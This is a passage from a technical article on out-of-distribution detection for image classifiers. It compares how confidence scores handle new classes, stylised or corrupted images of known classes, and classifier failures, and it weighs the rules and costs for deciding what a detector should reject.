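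The grades also depend on how CLIP measures similarity. The two kinds of shift tend to occur together in ImageNet-21K, so some combinations of grades had too few pictures to test. Even with grades, anyone who deploys a detector still has to choose a threshold.

Appearance mattered less than content in these tests. The AUROC of MSP fell by about 2 points with each covariate grade, perhaps because an unusual appearance makes the object harder to recognise. Long and colleagues then tested larger changes by generating pictures in 51 styles, including stained glass, pixel art and cut paper. Several detectors rejected unseen classes more readily as the style became more extreme, although the AUROC of MSP rose by only 0.2 points per grade. They suspect that detectors treat a strong enough style as unfamiliar content.

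## Why does a change of style or image quality look like a new class?

A pencil sketch of a cat has ears and whiskers but no colour and little fur texture. If a classifier trained on photographs relies on colour and texture, the sketch produces a weaker response for "cat". Blur has a similar effect because it removes fine detail. An unseen object can also produce a weak response, because it lacks many of the patterns the network has learned. A confidence score reflects only how strong and how one-sided the response is, so a low score doesn't show whether the input is a familiar class in a new style or a new class.

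The simplified formula from Pearce and colleagues shows how a sketch can score lower than an image from a new class. Suppose a ten-class network maps the sketch to a feature vector of length 5 with a cosine of 0.7 to the "cat" weights. The sketch then has an MSP of 0.865 and a max logit of 3.5. The fox in the earlier example had an MSP of 0.994 and a max logit of 6.4, so any threshold on either score that accepts the sketch also accepts the fox.

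### Known objects that rank below new ones

Yang and colleagues measured how often this happens by comparing altered pictures of known classes with the new classes in ImageNet-OOD. They took the altered pictures from three datasets. ImageNet-C contains ImageNet photographs with blur, noise, compression and other corruptions. ImageNet-R has 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, including cartoons, origami, tattoos and toys. ImageNet-Sketch has 50,000 sketches covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

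The table gives AUROC averaged over 13 convolutional networks. Each column uses a different set of known inputs, and the unfamiliar inputs always come from ImageNet-OOD. The first column repeats the earlier results for ordinary photographs.

| Score | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted | Renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.8% | 55.5% | 48.0% | 46.4% |
| Max logit | 80.5% | 52.3% | 40.4% | 41.0% |
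| Energy | 79.9% | 51.5% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| ASH-B | 79.5% | 51.5% | 46.2% | 41.8% |
| ViM | 79.8% | 46.4% | 35.9% | 31.8% |
| KNN | 59.3% | 39.7% | 36.9% | 26.3% |

An AUROC below 50% means the detector ranks more pairs of known and new objects wrongly than correctly. With the energy score, a random photograph of a new object scores as more familiar than a random sketch of a known one about 60% of the time. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC on sketches from 39.9% to 60.1% but cut the AUROC on ordinary photographs from 79.9% to 20.1%.

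MSP had the highest AUROC on all three altered sets among the nine detectors tested, though it was still close to chance.

Some of these low scores may be appropriate, because classifiers mislabel many altered pictures. Yang and colleagues therefore ran a second test using only pictures that the classifier labelled correctly. They set each detector's threshold to reject 75% of ImageNet-OOD, then counted how many of the correctly labelled pictures it also rejected.

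| Score | Ordinary photographs rejected | Corrupted pictures rejected | Renditions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 18.0% | 53.6% | 41.9% |
| Max logit | 17.8% | 65.6% | 58.7% |
| Energy | 19.3% | 67.4% | 61.2% |
| ReAct | 27.1% | 73.5% | 68.0% |
| ViM | 22.2% | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| KNN | 57.8% | 92.3% | 83.1% |

The Energy detector rejects two thirds of the corrupted pictures that the classifier labels correctly, more than three times its rate for ordinary photographs. So the classifier's errors can't fully explain why the detector mistakes corrupted pictures for new classes.

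Yang and colleagues write that correctly labelled corrupted pictures tend to score even lower than pictures of new classes. At this threshold, this is true of ViM, KNN and Mahalanobis distance, which reject more than 75% of the corrupted pictures. The other four detectors reject a smaller share of corrupted pictures than of new classes, so they can still partly tell the two apart.

### Is it only that sketches look more unusual?

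Renditions may score low simply because they look less like the training photographs than ImageNet-OOD pictures do. To check this, Yang and colleagues measured each picture's distance to its closest ImageNet photograph, using features from a separate network trained on other images without labels. They divided ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD each into 100 subsets of pictures with similar distances. They then measured how well a ResNet-50's scores separated each subset from ordinary ImageNet photographs.

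AUROC generally rose with distance. But at similar distances, energy, ViM and ReAct separated ordinary photographs from renditions better than from new classes, which is the opposite of what a detector meant to find new classes should do.

Yang and colleagues fitted a straight line to each dataset's results and compared the AUROC that the lines predict at distance zero. For energy, the 95% confidence interval was 85.0% to 87.4% for renditions and 75.5% to 77.9% for new classes. The intervals for ViM and ReAct also did not overlap. Those for MSP did, so the test doesn't show that MSP reacts more strongly to style than to new classes at equal distance.

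The result also depends on the network used to measure the distances. If its features give little weight to style, a rendition and a photograph at the same measured distance may not be equally unusual.

The scores can respond differently to a small change in an image, as Yang and colleagues showed with a photograph of an ostrich. A ResNet-50 labelled the original correctly with an MSP near 100%, and MSP, energy, ViM and ReAct all ranked it above 99% of the new-class pictures in ImageNet-OOD. When they zoomed in, the label stayed correct and MSP fell only to 98%, which still ranked the photograph above 95.3% of ImageNet-OOD. Energy now ranked it above 83.7%, while ViM and ReAct ranked it above only about 61%.

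If the zoom lowers all the logits by a similar amount, the energy score falls while MSP stays about the same. ViM and ReAct also use the features, so their scores can shift with changes that hardly affect the label. One picture can't show how often this happens, but the example is consistent with the rejection rates for correctly labelled pictures.

Yang and colleagues also looked for pictures that MSP ranked as familiar but a newer score ranked as unfamiliar. ViM tended to give low scores to pictures that resemble textures, and ASH-B to pictures that resemble text. Both kinds of picture were more prominent in OpenImage-O than in ImageNet-OOD, which helps explain why these two scores no longer outperformed MSP on ImageNet-OOD.

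In the last of these tests, Yang and colleagues used five ResNet-50 networks with random weights. They argued that a sound detector should score about 50% on any comparison, because an untrained network has no familiar classes. The seven detectors tested did so on ImageNet-OOD, but they flagged severely blurred photographs as unfamiliar and ranked severely noisy ones as more familiar than clean photographs. Results were similar for two other convolutional architectures, except for ViM on one of them.

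Even random filters respond differently to smooth and grainy images, so a score can separate blurred from sharp pictures without any learned knowledge of objects. But this doesn't explain all the errors of trained networks, which rank renditions as unfamiliar, whereas the untrained networks tended to rank them as familiar. Training must therefore contribute to these errors, which fits the idea that renditions lack patterns the network learned during training.

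### Corrupted pictures with confident wrong labels

Corruption can also cause the opposite error, a wrong label with a high score. For example, blur might hide the muzzle that identifies a dog but leave a rounded outline that the network associates with cats. Corruption can also strengthen a network's features, as impulse noise did in the age-estimation network that Kang and colleagues studied.

Zhu and Zhang (2025), in *TrustLoRA*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tested it on increasingly corrupted images. As the corruption grew more severe, confidence became steadily worse at separating wrong answers from right ones, and the scores of the two groups overlapped. The network was also poor at distinguishing known from unseen classes when the images of known classes were corrupted.

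Suppose a classifier labels ten blurred pictures. Seven answers are right, with maximum softmax probabilities (MSPs) of 0.98, 0.95, 0.90, 0.82, 0.74, 0.66 and 0.58, and three are wrong, with MSPs of 0.93, 0.79 and 0.61. A threshold of 0.75 accepts four right answers and two wrong ones. Raising it to 0.95 removes both errors but leaves only two right answers. No threshold separates the right answers from the wrong ones.

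Zhu and Zhang also describe an earlier finding that the scores of wrong answers are much closer to those of unseen classes than to those of right answers. A low score on a corrupted image may therefore come from a new object, a known object with the wrong label or a known object with the right one. They give the example of a car that drives into bad weather and later, in the countryside, encounters a deer, which its classifier was never trained to recognise. The system needs to flag the deer, but in bad weather it also needs to identify which of its ordinary labels are still correct.

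### Adding altered pictures to the benchmark

Ordinary benchmarks can hide the confusion between style and class because they often leave out altered pictures of known classes or count them as OOD. In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) added such pictures to the inputs a detector should accept. They argued that detectors based on a network's output rely too heavily on changes in appearance. This works when new classes look very different from the training data, but it fails when known classes change appearance and new classes look similar to the training data.

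A detector can do almost perfectly on the ordinary benchmark without using what the pictures show. One score measured only image style, using the mean and standard deviation of each channel in the network's first convolutional layer. These statistics mostly describe properties such as contrast and texture. On a network trained on MNIST digits, the score separated the digits from notMNIST, a set of letters, with an AUROC of 99.8%. It did slightly better against photographs of objects and scenes.

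Yang, Zhou and Liu then added photographed house numbers and digits from another handwriting collection to the known inputs. MSP's AUROC against notMNIST fell from 88.8% to 32.5%, and energy's fell from 99.7% to 25.5%. When a digit was paired with a letter, both detectors now usually ranked the letter as more familiar.

Their remedy, a score called SEM, tries to remove the effect of style:

SEM = log p(x) − log p(x_n)

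Here p(x) is the estimated density of the network's final features, and p(x_n) is the density of the first-layer style statistics. Yang, Zhou and Liu assume that the final features combine independent information about content and style, so p(x) = p(x_s) p(x_n). Dividing p(x) by p(x_n) then leaves p(x_s), the density of the content.

For example, suppose log p(x) is −4 for a photograph of a cat, −8 for a photograph of a fox and −12 for a sketch of a cat. The sketch is the least familiar of the three when only the final features are used. If log p(x_n) is −2 for both photographs and −9 for the sketch, the SEM scores are −2 for the cat photograph, −6 for the fox and −3 for the sketch, so both cats rank above the fox.

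The subtraction is only approximate in practice, because the two densities come from different layers and may not measure the same style information. Style and content also aren't always independent. Ships, for example, often appear against blue water, so removing colour information may remove evidence about the class.

Yang, Zhou and Liu tested SEM on digits, CIFAR-10 objects and chest X-rays for diagnosing COVID-19. The altered known inputs included corrupted photographs for CIFAR-10 and images from other hospitals for the X-rays. The table gives AUROC with these inputs included.

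| Training data and unseen classes | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis | SEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, near | 36.1% | 31.6% | 69.8% | 88.5% |
| Digits, far | 54.9% | 54.2% | 67.5% | 69.7% |
| Objects, near | 71.6% | 65.9% | 72.5% | 75.7% |
| Objects, far | 72.3% | 67.0% | 74.4% | 78.4% |
| Chest X-rays, near | 21.7% | 45.5% | 80.0% | 97.2% |
| Chest X-rays, far | 29.7% | 53.2% | 82.4% | 81.7% |

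SEM beats MSP and energy in every row. On objects, though, the gain is modest, and SEM has a worse FPR@95 than energy on near classes (86.8% against 82.7%). The gain on X-rays is very large, but that test had only 375 altered known images.

On digits, removing style also accounts for little of the gain on near classes. The density of the final features reached 87.3% by itself, and subtracting the style term added only 1.2 points. On far classes, subtracting it added 8.9 points, from 60.8% to 69.7%.

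SEM also benefits from fine-tuning, which trains the network further so that its style statistics separate ordinary images from artificially altered ones. Without fine-tuning, SEM scored 83.0% on near classes and 56.7% on far ones, and Mahalanobis distance scored higher on the far classes.

Ignoring style makes detection worse when style could help distinguish the inputs. On the ordinary digit benchmark, the AUROC for detecting textures was 99.9% with energy but 77.3% with SEM.

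### The same detectors under both tests

OpenOOD v1.5 allows a direct comparison on ImageNet because it keeps the classifier and the unseen classes the same and changes only the known inputs. Its full-spectrum test adds images from ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-V2 (new photographs of the same thousand classes) to the known inputs. The table gives AUROC for a ResNet-50.

| Score | Near, standard | Near, full-spectrum | Far, standard | Far, full-spectrum |
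|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0% | 60.8% | 85.2% | 72.3% |
| GradNorm | 73.0% | 62.7% | 90.3% | 83.5% |
| SHE | 73.8% | 61.2% | 90.9% | 83.0% |

Most of the detectors tested lost more than 10 points on near classes. MOS, which trains the classifier with classes arranged in groups, lost the least, falling from 72.9% to 66.2%.

These averages depend on how many altered pictures the test includes. The known inputs consist of about 45,000 ordinary test photographs and 50,000 pictures from the three added sets. Since AUROC counts pairs, the full-spectrum value is a weighted average:

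AUROC(full) = (45/95) × AUROC(ordinary) + (50/95) × AUROC(added)

For MSP on near classes, 60.8 = 0.474 × 76.0 + 0.526 × AUROC(added), so the AUROC for the added pictures is about 47%. This is close to the 48.0% that MSP scored on renditions against ImageNet-OOD, which has different unseen classes. The full-spectrum score of 60.8% therefore averages fairly good detection on ordinary photographs with roughly chance performance on the added pictures. On far classes, the same calculation gives about 61% for the added pictures, so MSP can still partly separate them from very different objects.

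Accuracy also falls, from 76.2% on the ordinary photographs to 54.4% on the full mixture, which implies that the classifier labels only about 35% of the added pictures correctly. A perfect full-spectrum detector would accept all of them, including the roughly 65% with wrong labels. This is correct if the goal is to detect new classes, but not if the goal is to detect the classifier's failures.

### Small artefacts in medical and industrial images

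The changes described so far affect the whole image. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied small additions to otherwise ordinary images, such as ink marks beside a skin lesion. The name comes from a psychology experiment in which people counting basketball passes between players in white shirts often missed a person in a black gorilla suit. Anthony and colleagues found that detectors were usually better at catching an artefact when it resembled the part of the image the classifier relied on.

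Anthony and colleagues mainly used a classifier that labelled skin lesions as malignant or benign. They trained it on images without artefacts, then gave it images with ink marks or colour charts. They classed each artefact as similar or dissimilar to the lesions by comparing their average colours. For example, red ink was similar, and green, purple and black ink were dissimilar. They also tested ink marks on pills and metal nuts, and grey squares added to chest X-rays. Across these tests, they evaluated 40 detectors in 3,795 configurations.

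With Mahalanobis distance, AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink. Some other difference between the images could have caused this gap, so Anthony and colleagues recoloured the charts. They turned the red, orange and yellow ones black and gave the others the average colour of a lesion. Most detectors still did better on the lesion-coloured charts.

The chest X-rays provide stronger evidence that the classifier's training causes the effect. With a classifier trained to recognise enlarged hearts, which appear bright, Mahalanobis distance detected bright squares better than dark ones. AUROC was on average 6.3% lower for the darkest squares than for the brightest. Anthony and colleagues then darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new classifiers. This made dark squares easier to detect than bright ones, and AUROC was 4.3% lower for the brightest squares than for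 the darkest.

Detectors based on internal features were the most affected, with AUROC on the real skin artefacts averaging 7.1 points lower for dissimilar colours, compared with 1.5 points lower for detectors that use the output or the last layer before it. The effect on MSP varied between tasks. For ink on pills, it scored 78.5% on similar colours and 78.3% on dissimilar ones, but on metal nuts it fell from 58.8% to 45.3%. These industrial tests contained only 18 and 16 images with ink, so the exact figures are uncertain.

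Anthony and colleagues suggest that the feature-based detectors lose more because changes in artefact colour tend to lie along directions in which the training features vary widely. Mahalanobis distance gives little weight to changes along such directions. In support, they found a moderate correlation (0.47) between how much the training features varied along a direction and how well that direction separated similar from dissimilar ink.

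They then removed the five directions most sensitive to the colour of the charts and tested several feature-based detectors on ink, a different kind of artefact. The gap between colours narrowed, though choosing the directions required examples of artefacts. Randomly varying the colours during training was less reliable. It narrowed the gap for some detectors and widened it for others, and strong variation reduced classification accuracy by 5.5 points.

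A detector that reconstructs the image with a diffusion model, however, showed no loss on dissimilar colours in any of the three skin tests. With Mahalanobis distance, the choice of network layer could reverse the pattern. Artefacts covering more than a tenth of the image were easy to detect in any colour, so Anthony and colleagues left them out of the comparison.

Artefacts that detectors miss can still make the classifier less accurate. Purple ink reduced the skin classifier's accuracy by 20 points, and black ink reduced it by 9. Anthony and colleagues also cite earlier work that compared medical images with and without an artefact. It found that confidence on images with some artefacts was as high as on ordinary images. Any confidence threshold that rejects those images will also reject many ordinary ones.

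## Should a known object in an unfamiliar style be rejected or classified?

A pencil sketch of a cat shows a known class in a style the classifier wasn't trained on. Some researchers want the detector to accept it, because "cat" is still the right label. Others would reject it, because nobody has tested the classifier on sketches. A third group would accept it only if the classifier labels it correctly. The choice determines which of a detector's rejections count as mistakes.

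### One thousand inputs under three rules

Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 pictures. Of these, 700 are clean photographs of known classes, and it labels 630 of them correctly. Another 200 are blurred photographs of the same classes, and it labels 140 of them correctly. The last 100 show new classes. The table shows the decisions of a perfect detector under three rules, which are to reject new classes, to reject any shifted input, and to reject any input the classifier gets wrong.

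| Inputs | Number | New-class rule | Any-shift rule | Correctness rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, right label | 630 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Clean, wrong label | 70 | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Blurred, right label | 140 | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| Blurred, wrong label | 60 | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| New class | 100 | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| **Total rejected** | | 100 | 300 | 230 |
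| **Wrong labels accepted** | | 130 | 70 | 0 |
| **Right labels discarded** | | 0 | 140 | 0 |

The three rules agree on 730 pictures and disagree on 270. The any-shift rule rejects all 200 blurred photographs, which the new-class rule accepts. The correctness rule accepts 140 of the blurred photographs but rejects 70 clean ones that both other rules accept.

The two zeros in the last column follow from how the rule defines its target, so they don't show that any real detector could come close to it.

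### Classify it, because the label still applies

Yang, Zhou and Liu, who introduced full-spectrum detection, argue that treating a change of appearance as a sign of OOD contradicts machine learning's primary goal of generalising beyond the training distribution. The field of domain generalisation tries to make classifiers label known classes correctly in new styles. Under the any-shift rule, users would never benefit from its progress, because the detector would reject all 200 blurred photographs even if a better classifier labelled every one correctly.

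Zhang and colleagues give two further reasons. First, a person sorting pictures of dogs and cars wouldn't mark an odd-looking dog as unknown. Second, a rejection usually means that the classifier gives no answer or gives one with a warning, so needless rejections waste whatever ability it has to classify unusual pictures. The comparison with a person is good evidence about what the label means, but weaker evidence about whether to trust the classifier, which may not recognise the dog as a person would.

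Classifying the object is also the mainstream position. Yang and colleagues write in their survey that, in most tasks, the "distribution" in "out-of-distribution" should refer to the labels. If both the classes and the appearance change, they want a model that detects the new classes and handles the new appearance.

The rule's drawback is that a perfect new-class detector accepts every blurred photograph that the classifier gets wrong. The user then receives 60 wrong labels without warning, plus 70 more on clean photographs. A defender of the rule can reply that these are the classifier's errors and that a separate check should catch them.

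That reply is convincing if the goal is to find new classes. The survey describes novelty detection as a search for examples that people can study or use to teach the model more classes. Someone collecting new species would want the 100 pictures that the new-class rule rejects. The correctness rule would give them 230, including 130 of species already on the list. The reply is much less helpful to someone who acts on each label as it arrives, unless the separate check exists.

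### Reject it outside the conditions of validation

Accuracy measured on clean photographs does not establish accuracy on shifted ones. We know that accuracy falls from 90% to 70% under blur in the example only because the example stipulates it. A hospital that installs a new scanner does not know how accurate its classifier is on the new images until someone labels a set of them. The strongest case for the any-shift rule is that, although a label in this situation may well be right, nobody has yet measured how often such labels are right.

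In their survey, Yang and colleagues side with the mainstream view but make exceptions for high-risk work such as medical image classification, for privacy-sensitive uses, and for models not designed to transfer, such as a program that plays one game. In these cases, they expect the model to predict only on inputs drawn exactly from the training distribution.

Anthony and colleagues apply a version of this rule to artefacts in medical images. An ink mark beside a lesion doesn't change whether the lesion is malignant, but they count the photograph as OOD. They point out that such artefacts make the classifier less accurate and can't be detected from medical metadata. A new scanner or hospital normally appears in the records, so a lookup can flag it.

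This position is closer to the correctness rule than it seems, because it appeals to accuracy. It treats an artefact as a warning that the label may be wrong, and rejects the whole group because nobody can tell which labels are wrong. Rejecting the blurred group removes 60 errors but also discards 140 correct answers.

The question is also unsettled in medicine. For their chest X-ray benchmark, Yang, Zhou and Liu imagined a system that learns to diagnose COVID-19 from images collected in the Valencia region of Spain. They counted X-rays from two other sources, one of them Hannover Medical School, as inputs to accept, because a useful system must diagnose those reliably too. Li and colleagues likewise list images from different hospitals among the inputs that a model should handle rather than merely flag.

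The benchmark sets a sensible goal for a detector, but it doesn't establish that accepting its outside images would be safe. All 375 X-rays from the two outside sources come from COVID-positive cases, so a classifier that called every outside image positive would get them all right. These images can't show how often the classifier would diagnose COVID-19 in uninfected patients at those hospitals.

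The any-shift rule also makes it hard to decide which differences count as a shift. Every new photograph differs from the training photographs in some way, and it's impossible to tell from a single image whether it came from exactly the same distribution. Anthony and colleagues acknowledge this and define OOD separately for each of their tests because, they argue, an absolute boundary would presuppose a perfect detector.

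The practical answer is to list the conditions under which the model has been tested, such as specific scanners, a given range of exposure and no ink. The survey treats the reason for rejecting new classes as obvious, but asks anyone who wants to detect changes of appearance to name a setting where that is useful. Factory inspection clearly qualifies, because a scratched part is still the same kind of part and the inspector is looking for the scratch. Detecting forged paintings also qualifies, because the subject is familiar and the surface reveals the forgery.

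### Let the classifier's own result decide

Averly and Chao, in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023), define the target by the classifier's errors. Let f(x) be the label that the classifier gives to input x, and let y be the true label. The target is

z = +1 (accept) if f(x) = y, and z = −1 (reject) if f(x) ≠ y.

This is failure detection, so every input from a new class gets −1.

Averly and Chao argue that users want to avoid acting on wrong labels, whatever caused them. Mislabelling a clean photograph of a known object can do as much harm as labelling a fox "dog". They also think their rule, which is to reject any input the classifier would mislabel, resolves the dispute over style, since sketches should be classified if the classifier is robust enough to label them correctly and rejected otherwise.

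They treat the other two positions as special cases of the correctness rule. If the classifier in the example labelled all 900 pictures of known classes correctly, the correctness rule would reject only the 100 new ones, the same pictures the new-class rule rejects. If it labelled every clean photograph correctly and every blurred one wrongly, the correctness rule would reject the same 300 pictures as the any-shift rule.

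The arithmetic is right, but it leaves out what the other camps believe. Advocates of full-spectrum detection want the detector to accept a blurred dog even when the classifier fails on it, because dogs are a known class. Someone can also reject images from an untested scanner without thinking that every label would be wrong.

Averly and Chao's measurements are good evidence against using one fixed policy for all classifiers. An ordinary ResNet-50 labelled 36.2% of the renditions in ImageNet-R correctly, so accepting them all would let through nearly two wrong labels for every right one. A large CLIP model labelled 87.7% correctly, so rejecting them all would discard about seven right labels for each error prevented.

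The drawback of this flexibility is that the set of pictures to reject can change whenever the model does. Suppose a new classifier keeps all the right answers in the example and adds some, correctly classifying 665 of the clean photographs and 180 of the blurred ones. The correctness rule now rejects 35 + 20 + 100 = 155 pictures instead of 230, so it accepts 75 pictures it used to reject, although the pictures themselves are the same. The other two rules still reject the same 100 and 300.

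Under the correctness rule, a detector should reject the inputs its classifier gets wrong. A benchmark therefore can't use one list of inputs to reject for every classifier, and detectors tested on different classifiers face different tasks. If a classifier gets everything wrong, a detector that rejects everything scores perfectly, but the system is useless. A failure-detection score therefore means little without the classifier's accuracy. Averly and Chao intend detection to depend on the model, and they report accuracy alongside it.

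The true label is unknown at deployment, which is a problem both for a rule that rejects wrong labels and for one that rejects new classes. Under both rules, researchers use true labels to test the detector, but the detector has to estimate the answer in use. The any-shift rule has an advantage here for at least some shifts, because a program can look up which scanner was used or measure the blur.

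Lucky guesses are a more serious problem for the correctness rule. If a classifier labels 100 photographs so blurred that nothing in them distinguishes a cat from a dog, it is in effect guessing and will be right about 50 times. Under the rule, the detector should accept those 50 and reject the rest, but no information in the pictures separates the two groups, so any score would have an expected AUROC of 50% on them. A detector can at best estimate the probability that a label is right, which is one half for each of these pictures.

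### The choice between generalising and detecting

Li and colleagues ask users to decide whether they want a correct label for a changed input or a warning that the input has changed. They argue that a classifier's output is a poor source of such warnings because designers try to keep changes in appearance from affecting it.

If a cat moves to the left in a picture, a convolutional layer's activations move left with it. Averaging over positions in a later step then keeps the features, and therefore the logits, nearly the same. Training on randomly altered copies of each picture has a similar effect for other changes. If this training made the network completely insensitive to blur, a blurred photograph and its clean original would have the same logits, and no confidence score could distinguish them.

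Averly and Chao set each classifier's MSP threshold to accept 95% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, then counted how many renditions and sketches of known classes passed.

| Classifier | Renditions, right label | Renditions accepted | Sketches, right label | Sketches accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 36.2% | 71.6% | 24.1% | 65.7% |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 60.6% | 92.3% | 35.5% | 78.4% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 77.6% | 94.1% | 48.2% | 83.7% |
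| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 87.7% | 96.1% | 59.6% | 87.4% |

The better a classifier performed on a style, the less often MSP flagged it. With the largest CLIP model, MSP accepted renditions slightly more often than ordinary photographs, so it did not detect the change in style. This is fine for someone who wants labels, but not for someone who needs to know that the style has changed.

Part of the jump from the ordinary ResNet-50 to the first CLIP model may also be due to lower confidence on ordinary photographs, which lowers the threshold and lets the classifier accept more inputs of every kind. This is less likely to explain the trend among the CLIP models, which accepted more renditions and sketches even as their accuracy on a fresh set of photographs of the same classes rose from 59.5% to 75.8%.

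Training a network to be unsure about new classes can make it less accurate on known ones. Li and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 normally and another with outlier exposure, which adds pictures of other classes and trains the network to give every label equal probability on them. The second network was better at detecting most of the new classes, but its accuracy on covariate-shifted pictures of known classes was more than 10% lower. Its accuracy also fell on ordinary test pictures, so the covariate shift doesn't explain all of the loss. The comparison covers one small network and one set of extra pictures, so the size of the loss may not be typical.

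The choice is less strict than Li and colleagues suggest, because it applies only when a single output must both ignore blur and report it. A separate program can measure sharpness or read the scanner's name while the classifier ignores both. Their argument from design is about detecting appearance changes, and it gives no reason why a system shouldn't accept a blurred dog and reject a fox. The obstacles to doing this are the overlap and missing information described earlier.

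### What the task is meant to cover

Kaur, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Using Semantic Information for Defining and Detecting OOD Inputs*, define out-of-distribution inputs as those outside the intended distribution, which covers all the inputs the classifier is supposed to handle and is wider than the training distribution. Their example is a classifier that distinguishes sitting birds from flying birds and was trained on birds in trees and birds in the sky. A bird sitting on snow or water is unfamiliar but belongs to the intended distribution, while a dog or a tree without a bird falls outside it.

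Formally, an input belongs to the intended set if its probability under the intended distribution is above some small ε. That distribution can't be observed, so Kaur and colleagues estimate it from the relevant part of each training image. In one of their methods, a segmentation network assigns every pixel to a known class or to the background. The score is the average softmax confidence over the pixels assigned to a known class, so snow behind a bird doesn't directly affect the score.

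One experiment tested the method on pictures of land and water with no birds in them, using a classifier that separates water birds from land birds. The method detected 99.0% of the pictures, while the best of five earlier detectors caught 41.8%. The gain is large, but it comes from pictures with no bird, so it doesn't show whether the method would reject or classify a bird drawn in ink.

Kaur and colleagues also prove that, with enough training pictures, their estimate comes within a fixed distance of the intended distribution. The proof assumes that the relevant parts of the training pictures lie within that same distance of it. This is plausible for birds on snow, once the background is cut away, but doubtful for cartoon birds, because the bird itself looks different. Photographs also can't show whether the designer meant the classifier to handle cartoons, so someone has to specify that.

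Under this position, unlike the new-class rule, blurry or dark images count as OOD when they are difficult to label. Suppose people can't identify the object in 30 of the 200 blurred photographs. On this reading, the detector should reject those 30 and the 100 new-class pictures, 130 in all. The decision doesn't depend on whether the classifier is right, so the detector should accept a blurred dog that any person would recognise even if the classifier calls it a cat, and reject an unreadable smear even if the classifier happens to guess correctly.

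The label "dog" still applies to a photograph of a dog however blurred it is, but past some point the picture no longer contains the evidence for that label. Improving the classifier can't restore that evidence.

### Where the dispute is about words

Some of the disagreement comes from the term "out-of-distribution" itself. Zhang and colleagues formally define a distribution as OOD if nearly all of its pairs of picture and label fall in a region with practically no probability in training. Their example is a car shown to an animal classifier. But if all the training pictures were photographs, sketches of cats also meet the definition, because a sketch labeled "cat" never occurred in training. In their benchmark, they nevertheless count altered pictures of known classes as in-distribution. This is reasonable given the benchmark's purpose of detecting new classes, but it doesn't follow from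 the definition.

The boundary between class and appearance can also depend on how the labels are defined. In the study by Anthony and colleagues, ink on skin is a covariate shift, but ink on a metal nut is a semantic shift, because the labels there are kinds of defect and ink is a defect the classifier hasn't learned. One of the classifiers Kaur and colleagues test separates grey from non-grey hair, and they treat bald men as OOD. Someone who read "non-grey hair" as "everyone else" would accept them. Clearer labels, rather than better detectors, can settle such cases.

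"Reject" is ambiguous as well. It can mean that the system withholds its label, reports a new class, or passes the picture to a person. A system could label the sketch "cat" and note that the style is unfamiliar, which would satisfy much of what both sides ask for. It would also distinguish new objects from misread ones. The two sides would still disagree about whether anyone should act on the label before checking it.

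### Where it turns on costs

Whether to reject or classify depends on how much worse a wrong label is than a human review. Suppose that reviewing one picture counts as a loss of 1, accepting a wrong label counts as a loss of e, and reviewers are always right. For the 200 blurred photographs, accepting every label gives a total loss of 60e and rejecting them all gives a loss of 200, so accepting is better if e is below about 3.3. In general, accepting every label in a group is better when (1 − a)e is below 1, where a is the classifier's accuracy on that group.

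A confidence detector can reject some of the photographs and let the classifier label the rest. If it rejects 36 of the 60 misread photographs and, by mistake, 14 of the 140 correctly labelled ones, that leaves 50 photographs to review and 24 wrong labels. Counting each review as 1 and each wrong label as e, the total is 50 + 24e.

| Cost of one wrong label, in reviews | Accept all blurred | Use the confidence detector | Reject all blurred |
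|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 74 | 200 |
| 4 | 240 | 146 | 200 |
| 10 | 600 | 290 | 200 |

Each policy is the best choice in one row, although the classifier and photographs are the same in all of them. The detector is best when a wrong label is as bad as about 1.4 to 6.25 reviews. Above that range, it is better to reject every blurred photograph, even though most of the discarded labels are right. Raising the detector's threshold as errors become more serious would make it the best choice over a wider range, but how much wider depends on how well its scores separate right labels from wrong ones.

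So a photo-sorting app and a cancer clinic can reasonably make opposite decisions about whether to reject images with the same blur. A perfect correctness detector would have a total loss of only 60 units here, and its loss would be no higher than that of the other policies whenever a wrong label is at least as bad as a review. The case for the any-shift rule therefore depends on not having a perfect correctness detector.

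This argument also depends on not knowing the classifier's accuracy on blurred photographs. If a wrong label is as bad as ten reviews, accepting every blurred photograph is better than rejecting them all only if the classifier labels more than 90% of them correctly. Someone who labelled 100 random blurred photographs and found that the classifier got 70 right would know its accuracy to within about 9 percentage points, which is enough to rule out 90%.

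## Does the best score depend on what should be rejected?

Max logit is slightly better than MSP at detecting new classes but clearly worse at detecting the classifier's failures, even on the same pictures. Yang and colleagues tested both scores on each task with their 13 convolutional networks, using ImageNet-OOD for the new classes. The table gives average AUROC.

| Score | New classes, ordinary photographs | Failures, ordinary photographs | Failures, corrupted | Failures, renditions | Failures, sketches |
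|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.8% | 86.9% | 80.8% | 76.1% | 76.8% |
| Max logit | 80.5% | 84.1% | 76.9% | 68.9% | 72.6% |
| Energy | 79.9% | 83.1% | 75.5% | 66.4% | 70.9% |
| Max cosine | 80.7% | 84.8% | 73.5% | 71.5% | 72.6% |
| ViM | 79.8% | 82.5% | 70.7% | 67.1% | 64.7% |
| ASH-B | 79.5% | 81.0% | 67.7% | 71.7% | 70.4% |

On ordinary photographs, max logit beats MSP by 0.7 points at detecting new classes but trails it by 2.8 points at detecting failures. The ranking also reverses on OpenImage-O, where ASH-B beats MSP by 5.5 points on new classes but scores lower on failures (88.3% against 90.0%).

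### Why max logit wins one task and loses the other

The two tasks differ only in whether the detector should reject known objects that the classifier mislabels, so those objects must cause the reversal. Suppose the classifier for cats, dogs and rabbits receives five pictures.

| Picture | Logits for cat, dog, rabbit | MSP | Max logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat, labelled "cat" | 9, 1, 0 | 0.9995 | 9 |
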